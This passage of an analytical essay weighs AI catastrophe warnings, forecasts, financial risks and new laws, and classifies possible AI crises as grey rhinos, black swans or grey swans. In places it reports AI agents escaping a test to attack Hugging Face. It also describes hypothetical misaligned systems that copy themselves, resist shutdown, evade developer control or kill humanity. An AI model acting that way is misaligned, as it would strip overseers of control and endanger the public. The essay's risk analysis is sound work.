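Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said he did not want to halt the training of new models. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

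Altman's warning, posted on X, was shorter and vaguer. He named two ways that AI could go "very badly": people could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026). He wanted safety techniques to stay ahead of the models' abilities, but gave no date or probability. He had also told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

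Elon Musk, the head of xAI, responded by pointing to his 2014 post, which said that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That warning had no deadline, so twelve years without a catastrophe did not count against it.

Many people who build these systems share the concern. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). In September, some current and former Anthropic employees said they believed there was a real risk of AI wiping out humanity.

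In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, even Amodei admitted that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would advance, and he called its exponential growth a "warning sign".

### What probabilities do forecasters give?

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked them how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

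The institute also asked when such an event would happen, if it happened at all. Assuming it did, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that it would be by 2035 and a 25 per cent chance that it would be by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 31 per cent by 2035 and 16 per cent by 2031. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

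An event of this size could fall far short of a global catastrophe. A single airliner crash caused by AI would qualify, and so would the botnet Amodei described. The institute therefore asked separately about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of people alive die within five years. That would be over 800 million people, more than 50 times as many as COVID-19 killed in 2020 and 2021. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

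| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by 5 for the two later dates and by more than 12 for 2030. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

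The experts also thought that rapid progress would endanger democracy, which bears on Altman's fear of concentrated power. They saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Some harm would build up gradually. The FBI recorded cybercrime losses of nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses spread over thousands of frauds might never count as a single event, even if the total became very large.

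Researchers' estimates of AI risk can vary considerably with the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked one group for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Many of the researchers were probably not reporting settled estimates.

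Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035. It did so in July 2025. In the same tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2 per cent, and AI specialists at about 12 per cent. The superforecasters' error about mathematics doesn't prove that they underestimated the risk of catastrophe, but they had based their low estimate partly on an expectation of slow progress. The institute's 2026 survey may be out of date too, since it closed about two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

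### Warnings of a financial crisis

AI could also cause a crisis without any machine getting out of control. The columnist Duncan Weldon wrote in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks*, published by a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school on 25 September 2026, that AI risk had "gone mainstream", but he was more interested in the danger to the economy. Investors had first worried that AI wouldn't work, and then, early in 2026, that it would work well enough to ruin software companies. By September they worried that AI companies were overvalued and were financing one another through circular deals.

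The largest data-centre companies were on course to invest about $800 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment would rise from 1.8 per cent of American output that year to 2.8 per cent in 2028, and noted that earlier technology booms had peaked at 2 to 5 per cent. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the railway and internet booms both ended in crashes.

The Clark Center asked its panel of finance experts whether the AI boom had substantially increased the economy's exposure to "a single concentrated source of tail risk" (Clark Center Forum, *Finance Panel*). Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* printed some of the answers. Loretta Mester agreed, because the biggest data-centre companies dominate stock indices and have taken on more debt. Steve Kaplan also agreed, but thought the expected benefits were worth the risk. John Cochrane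 disagreed, arguing that the worst dangers, such as war, hit many industries at once.

A second question was about chip suppliers such as Nvidia that help finance their own customers. Darrell Duffie thought this made the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker thought it made a wider crisis less likely, because losses would stay within the industry instead of reaching banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey was uncertain. The arrangement reminded him of Lucent and Nortel, telecoms suppliers that lent to their customers before the crash of 2000, but Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow.

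Other surveys had similar results. In a Federal Reserve survey, 87 per cent of respondents named AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed on 30 November thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next American recession. But they didn't expect one soon, and their most common answer for when it would start was 2029 or later.

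Economists have also warned about what happens if AI succeeds. In July more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now", according to Fortune (2026). They said AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They included mass job losses among the risks and higher living standards among the opportunities. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, was among those who said economists did not yet have the answers.

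### Reasons for doubt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society but expect the change to take time. They argue that its pace will depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do, and that many AI chief executives ignore these bottlenecks, for instance when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species.

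Their argument works best for harms that depend on adoption. AI can't replace a company's accountants until the company has reorganised its work, and that may take years. It works less well for attacks, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone there to adopt them. Institutions still affect how much damage an attack does, since a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack that would cripple a hospital without them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a broad set of defences, and they call resilience the most neglected. Alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would be only one of these defences.

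Others doubt that progress will be so fast. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, spoke in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10 per cent a year or more, because none has and because power plants and data centres take years to build. Some of the economists still raised existential risk as a remote possibility.

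Erdil's estimate of 20 per cent is far more cautious than Amodei's, but it is still well above the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 over the same two years, which is about 4 per cent if the yearly figure of 2 per cent is right. An intelligence explosion wouldn't have to end in disaster, but a government that prepares for pandemics would struggle to justify ignoring a 20 per cent chance of something so disruptive.

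Some critics object to the warnings themselves. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood deserves. Peter Slattery of MIT took the danger more seriously, but said nobody knew how well AI could keep improving itself. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright cases against AI companies, thinks journalists took their picture of the catastrophe from science fiction. Butterick (2026) complains in *Big AI to humanity* that stories about rogue machines designing a supervirus spread fear without showing what policies would help. He accepts that AI can hack its way out of a test, and in 2024 he predicted that a failure of alignment was more likely than malice to cause a catastrophe.

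Critics also question the companies' motives. Weldon noted that the laboratories might want to talk up their technology before selling shares to the public. A coordinated slowdown could also protect today's leading companies, and Amodei promised that they could slow down without losing their commercial advantage. These possible motives are good reasons to check the executives' claims against other evidence. The superforecasters have no shares to sell, however, and such motives explain less about their views or those of the employee who resigned.

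### How specific are the warnings?

The main warnings differ a great deal in whether they give a cause, a size, a deadline and a probability.

| Warning | Cause | Size of harm | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | None | Human extinction | None | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of misaligned agents builds a botnet | Hundreds of billions of dollars | March to September 2027, for the ability to do it | None |
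| Altman's post, September 2026 | Loss of control, or concentration of power | "Very badly" | None | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, smaller event | Most often cyberattacks and infrastructure errors | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62 per cent |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, catastrophe after rapid progress | Any that involves AI | Over 10 per cent of humanity | 2050 | 5 per cent |
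| Econbrowser, macroeconomists | Collapse in AI spending | An American recession | Most often 2029 or later | Likeliest cause, if a recession comes |

The extinction statement gives no cause, but longer works describe in detail how AI could cause human extinction. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells a story, with dates, in which an AI company automates its own research. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI kills humanity with biological weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), though they offer it as an illustration, not a forecast. Detail makes a story easier to check against events, but also less likely to come true as written, because every step has to happen. AI could still cause a catastrophe of this kind even if both stories are wrong about how.

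The experts' forecast of a smaller event comes closest to passing the five-question test for warnings set out earlier. They made it before any such disaster, it is public, and it gives a threshold, a deadline and a probability. The remaining question is how many similar warnings came to nothing. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of any. People who dismiss the warnings of 2026 can fairly cite such cases, but GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, while the agents of 2026 have already broken into another company.

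### What have governments and companies done?

In the United States, the main AI laws are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reporting within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and from 2028 will be the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

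These laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules that would go further by requiring regular reports on overall risk and at least one qualified outside evaluator for each developer. Amodei's essay of the same title compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

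The federal government has moved faster than that, though erratically. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

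Few forecasters had expected such a step so early. In the survey that closed two days before the directive, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the directive as such a restriction, because both models were already on the market, but it would probably count under the broader question of whether governments will intervene at all.

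On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

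The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

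By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators at every leading company. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

Governments and companies have done a good deal in response to the warnings within a single year. But they have not adopted Amodei's central request, a limit on how fast a company may improve its models, and their measures do little to help hospitals or power grids withstand an attack. The first compulsory audits in Illinois begin in 2028, but if Amodei is right, a swarm might be able to take over the internet by September 2027.

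## Which category would a sudden AI crisis fall into?

People have called AI a grey rhino, a black swan and a grey swan, but they were often talking about different dangers, and few of them meant a catastrophe.

Monahan (2024), in *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, applied Wucker's term "grey rhino" to work. Monahan heads research at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance labour. Upwork consulted more than 20 experts, who described AI as one of several grey rhinos arriving together, alongside remote working, falling real wages and other changes. Upwork also found that 36 per cent of business leaders did not expect generative AI to disrupt their workforce. This is some evidence of neglect, although 52 per cent did expect disruption and were starting to plan for it. One of the rhinos, young people's wish to choose where they work, is hardly a threat, and it suits Upwork's business.

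Wucker's remarks on AI were also about work. AI was not among the five threats she listed at Carnegie Council in June 2016, but a year later she said there that it was the grey rhino she had been spending a lot of time on. She cited estimates that automation put about half of jobs at risk in developed countries, and two-thirds or more in a manufacturing economy such as China's. She called the number of new jobs that robots would create "the big unknown". She does not appear to have published a view on catastrophic AI.

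For January 2025, Politico magazine asked 15 futurists and analysts for possible black swans, which its introduction defined as "unpredictable, unlikely episodes that aren't yet on the radar" (reprinted in Tufts University's *Alumni Media*). Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of generative AI, suggested the worst cyberattack in history. Attackers would take down a sizeable part of the world's infrastructure, either for ransom or to profit from a fall in the markets (Cybercrime Magazine's *‘Black Swan’ Event That Could Upend Life in 2025*, 2025). Marcus thought AI could help attackers with fake videos and fraudulent emails, and that programmers were using AI-written code without checking it for weaknesses (heise online's *AI as a black swan*).

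Marcus, in *Could 2025 see the largest cyberattack*, called such an attack a "small but very real possibility" and noted that it was number 24 on his list of 25 predictions for the year, so somebody was already anticipating it. No attack that year was as costly as NotPetya, malware that did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, but that doesn't refute his claim, since he called the possibility small. The Glittering Eye's *Non-Predictions* quotes Politico's editors boasting that several of the previous year's predictions had proved "eerily prescient", which seems inconsistent with calling the events unpredictable. Politico's list for 2026 included a scenario from Marcus in which the AI investment bubble bursts (Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026*), a possibility investors had been discussing for months.

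In November 2025 the Australian academic Cameron Shackell chose the middle colour. Shackell, in *Could a ‘grey swan’ event bring down the AI revolution?*, defines grey swans as events that people know could have a massive impact but "don't (or won't) adequately prepare for". This adds Wucker's idea of neglect to a term that usually describes only knowledge. He names three kinds:

- Security shocks include AI-assisted terrorism and a conflict over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.
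- Legal shocks include a ruling that AI companies must pay for the text and images they trained on.
- Innovation shocks include a free model good enough to wipe out the profits of today's leaders.

Most of these are dangers to the AI industry, not from it, and milder versions had already happened. Anthropic had agreed two months earlier to pay authors $1.5 billion and went on developing its models. In January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply on news of a cheap Chinese model from DeepSeek, but by the time Shackell wrote, the chipmaker Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion.

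In February 2026, Taleb told Bloomberg that the rally in AI shares was fragile because it depended on a few companies, and that some software firms might go bankrupt, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. He expected any fall to come as one big drop and said investors should always hold hedges, meaning investments that gain in a crash. He advises Universa, which sells such hedges, so he has an interest in the advice. He has also attacked ChatGPT for unreliable answers (U.Today's *Black Swan Author Taleb Blasts ChatGPT's Fundamental AI Mechanism*) and predicted that AI would transform medical education (U.Today's *Stunning AI Prediction Comes from The Black Swan Author Nassim Taleb*). None of these remarks concerns AI getting out of control or killing large numbers of people.

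### What AI researchers mean by "black swan"

Researchers who write about AI disasters often use "black swan", usually more loosely than Taleb does. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) uses it in *Algorithmic Black Swans* for large social harms that are hard to predict because progress in AI is hard to predict. In his main example, attackers exploit a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation to stage an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, which sets off a war. No compensation could repair such a loss, so he wants governments to act beforehand.

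The attack is not a black swan for Kolt's readers, because he has described it to them. But his case for acting early doesn't depend on calling it one. It rests partly on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Governments can easily change the course of a new technology but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so deeply embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

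Some of Kolt's proposals would work even against dangers nobody has thought of. He wants governments to use several unrelated safeguards, so that one mistake doesn't defeat them all, and to test their rules by experiment. For example, a regulator could plant flaws in high-risk systems and see whether bounty hunters find them. He also favours giving more weight to worst cases, citing the maximin rule, under which officials choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule helps less with unforeseen dangers, because officials can compare only the outcomes they have thought of.

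*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, uses "black swan" for "a rare but catastrophic failure". For example, a system might fail only on a rare combination of inputs. If this happens once in a million uses, a company that tests the system 100,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures, but its customers will trigger about 1,000 in the first billion uses. The company can calculate this only because it has imagined the failure, so "grey swan" would be a better name.

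The guide recommends designs in which several systems would have to fail together before anything terrible happened. If three systems each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, all three will fail together once in a billion uses. But if they are copies of one model with the same flaw, they may all fail on the same input, and the risk stays close to 1 in 1,000.

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) defines black swans more precisely. It argues that people can create one by misjudging a world that stays the same, whereas most engineers assume that black swans come from a changing world. The paper describes the world by its possible states, the actions open to a person, the probability that each action leads to each state, and the reward for each action in each state. The person misjudges some of these probabilities and rewards. An "S-black swan" is a combination of state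 and action that has a small real probability but that the person believes is impossible, and whose reward the person overestimates.

They prove that such distortions are harmless in very simple settings. If a person makes a single choice and receives the reward at once, a distortion that keeps the rewards in the same order leaves the best option looking best. But with three states and two steps, a distortion can make a worse plan look better. In their example of distorted judgement, most people would pay a premium of 15 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, although the average loss is only 10. These people give a rare loss too much weight, while an S-black swan requires people to rule it out.

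Lee and colleagues' best-known case is the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008. They say that only investors' perception of the bank changed in its last 72 hours. But a bank survives by borrowing, so a change in its investors' confidence is a change in the world it operates in. Taleb's turkey fits their definition better, because the butcher's plan never changed. Taleb also treats a black swan as a fault in the observer's model, so their idea is closer to his than it first appears. They also list COVID-19 as a black swan, although no specialist in epidemics thought a pandemic impossible.

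The definition in Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, is wider still. They take the plan that looks best according to somebody's model of the world and compare its real value with that of the plan that is truly best:

Δ = V(best plan) − V(plan that looks best)

Suppose a company expects a quick release of a new model to earn $100 million and a cautious release to earn $95 million. In reality, the quick release would earn $20 million and the cautious one $90 million. The company chooses the quick release and earns $70 million less than it could have. This difference is Δ, and Jin and Lee call a case like this a black swan event when Δ is large.

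The formula leaves out why the company was wrong. The company might never have imagined the failure, or it might have thought the failure likely and underestimated the cost, which sounds more like a grey rhino. Jin and Lee acknowledge in a footnote that many black swans become "merely rare events once partially understood". They also conclude that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems, but the theorem they rely on shows only that someone can construct a misperception with catastrophic results, not that every company has one.

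They propose making AI systems "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that improve under stress, by continually exposing them to new attacks in controlled conditions. This would turn some unknown dangers into known ones, but it would need better containment than OpenAI had in 2026, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test.

### Losing control of a system that speeds up AI research

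Suppose a company lets an AI model do most of the research on the model's successor. The model has a dangerous fault that the company's tests miss, and it passes the fault on to the successor. Within weeks, systems that nobody fully understands are copying themselves to other computers and resisting attempts to switch them off.

For anyone who follows the subject, the creation of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, is hard to describe as a black swan, although the forum post *AGI as a Black Swan Event* argues that it could be one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the fear of machines dominating people back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines and warned that people would need to keep it under control. The idea of this kind of event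 is therefore about 60 years old, but nobody knows which company would lose control, when, or through what fault.

How probable the event seemed, and whether anyone was neglecting it, depends on the observer.

| Observer | What the observer expected | Label for that observer |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near-certain disaster if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | White swan, if companies keep trying |
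| Someone who puts the chance at one in three and thinks governments are doing too little | A likely and neglected danger | Grey rhino, if one in three counts as "highly probable" |
| Someone who thinks it possible but very unlikely | Probably nothing | Grey swan |
| Someone who had dismissed it as science fiction | Nothing of the kind | Black swan |

Most people who have warned about losing control of AI don't belong in the top row, because they put the probability well below certainty or don't give one. They could still call it a white swan if every new generation of models brings the same risk, because the event becomes close to certain if the risk is repeated often enough. It may not if researchers reduce the risk quickly enough, so its certainty depends partly on how well people respond to the warnings.

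Sceptics can reject the label "grey rhino" without denying that the danger exists. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), Schneier explained that he had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction although he didn't believe AI threatened human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, and worth taking seriously without panic. If AI did escape control and kill most of humanity, he could truthfully say that he had known of the possibility but had not thought it probable.

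The public would probably be surprised even if the experts were not. Many people already expect some kind of trouble from AI, but few could follow the research inside a company closely enough to see this particular disaster coming. Employees might see worrying test results weeks before anyone else. If the company kept those results secret, the crisis could be a grey rhino to its employees but a black swan to the public.

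### An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine without using advanced AI. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be a new version of a familiar kind of event, and at least one serious attack of this kind over several decades is close to a white swan. The attack on aviation that Kolt describes belongs in the same category.

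AI could make such attacks larger as well as more frequent. According to an analysis of financial systems posted by DebateUS, advanced models greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting weaknesses. This makes attackers more likely to find flaws in several widely used systems at once, which could cause many organisations to fail together.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance of a crippling attack in any year. If the attacks are independent, about ten hospitals will be hit in an average year, and the chance that 50 or more are hit is practically zero. If all 1,000 instead run the same software, and attackers have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding a flaw that disables it everywhere, the average is still ten hospitals a year. But a typical century will have 99 quiet years and one in which every hospital fails. A health minister could learn very little from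 decades of quiet records about which situation the country was in.

Such a failure can happen without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airports and hospitals. Engineers had long worried about relying on a single supplier, though heise online gives the outage as an example of a black swan.

The category depends on how specific the description is. A serious attack is nearly certain to come, but the number of systems it will disable is much harder to estimate, so an attack large enough to be a catastrophe is a grey swan in Barth and Schreft's sense. It is also a grey rhino for any operator who knows about a weakness and keeps postponing the repair.

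### A cascade among many agents

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, who thought a good story should predict the traffic jam rather than the car. A traffic jam can form even when every driver is driving sensibly. A crisis could develop in the same way among millions of AI agents that trade, negotiate and manage computers for different owners, with each agent doing roughly what its owner wants.

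Stock markets have already had crises of this type. *Financial Black Swans Driven by Ultrafast Machine Ecology* describes how people and trading programs produced an unprecedented crash in five minutes on 6 May 2010. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. The same study identified 18,520 sudden price movements between 2006 and 2011, each lasting about a second, and called all of them black swans. At more than ten per trading day, they are too frequent to be outliers in Taleb's sense, although the 2010 crash may have been one for most investors.

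*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI endangers markets in three ways. Traders' predictions change the prices they are trying to predict, their AI systems react alike, and the traders gradually lose the skill to manage without AI. In the model, these effects reinforce one another, and a market can shift suddenly from varied strategies to nearly everyone following the same one.

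Mathematicians call this kind of jump a saddle-node bifurcation. Its simplest textbook form is

dx/dt = r + x²

Here x can stand for how alike the traders' strategies are, measured from a critical level, and r for the pressure to adopt AI. While r is negative, the market settles at x = −√(−r) and returns there after small shocks. If a shock pushes x above +√(−r), x grows without limit. As r rises towards zero, these two values move closer together, so smaller shocks are enough to push x past the upper one. Once r is positive, there is no value at which the market can settle, and x grows even without a shock. Small increases in the use of AI can therefore have almost no effect for years before a further small increase has a very large one.

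This is a theory rather than a record of actual crashes. The study also concludes that the change would be hard to reverse, but only if traders have lost their skills rather than chosen not to use them. Still, the model helps explain why a cascade is hard to forecast even for people who expect one. A regulator might know that the market is becoming more fragile without knowing the critical level or which small shock will trigger the cascade.

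A cascade among agents is therefore a grey swan. Specialists have described it, but nobody has a useful base rate for it outside financial markets. The risk has also been neglected more outside those markets. After 2010, American regulators added automatic trading pauses for individual shares to the existing ones for the whole market. No comparable safeguard covers agents that order supplies or run computer networks for thousands of companies.

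### A failure nobody has described

A failure that nobody has described is a black swan for everyone until it happens. No one can give an example, because describing the failure would remove it from the category. Such a failure can't be a grey rhino, although people can neglect general protections, such as spare capacity, that would have helped against it.

It may still be possible to estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. In 1953 the mathematician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a register of 500 AI accidents contained 40 kinds that had occurred only once, the chance that the next accident would be of a new kind would be about 40/500, or 8 per cent. The method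 assumes that conditions stay the same, which is doubtful while AI is changing quickly, and it doesn't estimate how bad the new accident would be. Somebody may also have already imagined an accident of a kind that isn't in the register.

Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on that last distinction. They divide catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. They want organisations to move as many as possible out of the first group by repeatedly imagining disasters in detail, a process they call dark speculation.

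Their model for this is a 2024 exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that scattered 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Nothing like this had ever happened, but insurers could use these details to work out which of their customers would be affected.

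For AI, one team would write such scenarios, and insurance underwriters working separately would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. Officials would then combine the results. In the simplest version, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from however many events occur:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a scenario is expected once in 200 years and would cost $40 billion on average, it adds $200 million to the expected loss each year.

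The total includes only the scenarios that somebody has written, so even with perfect estimates it would be too low. It would also rise whenever the writers thought of a new scenario, even if the world had become no more dangerous. And the underwriters would have no past cases to check their figures against. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove this uncertainty. They think it could correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because writers have to explain how each step would happen, which shows that some frightening scenarios are implausible.

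A scenario can help people prepare even if its probability is only a guess. An official who reads about AI agents disabling hospital software may discover that the hospitals have no paper records to fall back on. Paper records would be useful in many other emergencies, including some nobody has described.

### Can a threat with its own laws and summits still be neglected?

AI already gets plenty of attention. In September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it the "most challenging" issue facing humanity and warned that an unchecked race between the United States and China would lead to catastrophe (GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026)). Legislators have passed laws about it and presidents have discussed it at summits. AI would therefore no longer be a grey rhino if "neglected" meant "ignored".

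Wucker's definition also covers threats that people discuss but don't do enough about. How much is enough depends on how likely the disaster is. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1 in 100,000 may find the existing reporting laws excessive, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10 will find them too weak. They can agree on every fact about those laws and still disagree about whether the danger is neglected. So neglect can't settle an argument about probability, even though it looks like a separate part of the definition.

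Neglect is easier to judge one precaution at a time. Suppose a hospital has a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost it $20 million, an expected loss of $200,000 a year. If secure backups would prevent most of that loss and cost $50,000 a year, a hospital without them is neglecting the danger, even if world leaders hold summits about it.

Attention to one danger can also draw effort away from others. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026) that the AI risks in the headlines might not be the most worrying. Of the four scenarios, loss of control gets the most attention from AI companies and legislators. Governments have done less about cascades among ordinary agents, which could cause a crisis even if no single model is especially powerful.

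### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

All four scenarios end in a sudden crisis, but AI could also do its worst damage slowly. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which an extremely capable AI abruptly destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as fraud, false information, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken institutions and people's trust in them. A modest shock that a healthy society would have survived then causes a permanent collapse.

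In an accumulative catastrophe, people could see most of the damage as it happened, so the build-up would consist of several grey rhinos. The final shock might still surprise everyone. Officials could then truthfully say that nobody had foreseen it, but this would be a poor excuse, because they could have acted on the earlier damage without predicting the shock.

Kasirzadeh's idea is hard to test because it depends on a threshold beyond which society can't recover, and Kasirzadeh leaves others to locate it. Societies have recovered from wars and depressions that did enormous damage to their institutions. But the distinction does correct the common assumption that a sudden disaster must have a sudden cause. For example, a company could lose control of an AI system in an afternoon after spending two years cutting back the team that checked it.

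### What the law presumes

Legislators have already made some assumptions about what AI companies ought to foresee. California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's most advanced models will contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

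- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing that risk. It defines systemic risk partly by the models' "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety and society. Kolt had criticised drafts of the Act for concentrating on harm to individual consumers, and the final version partly addresses this criticism. Its preamble, which isn't binding, lists examples of systemic risk that courts can use to interpret the rest of the Act.

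| Scenario | California's SB 53 | The EU AI Act's preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of a system that speeds up AI research | Covers a model that evades control | Mentions problems of control and models that train other models |
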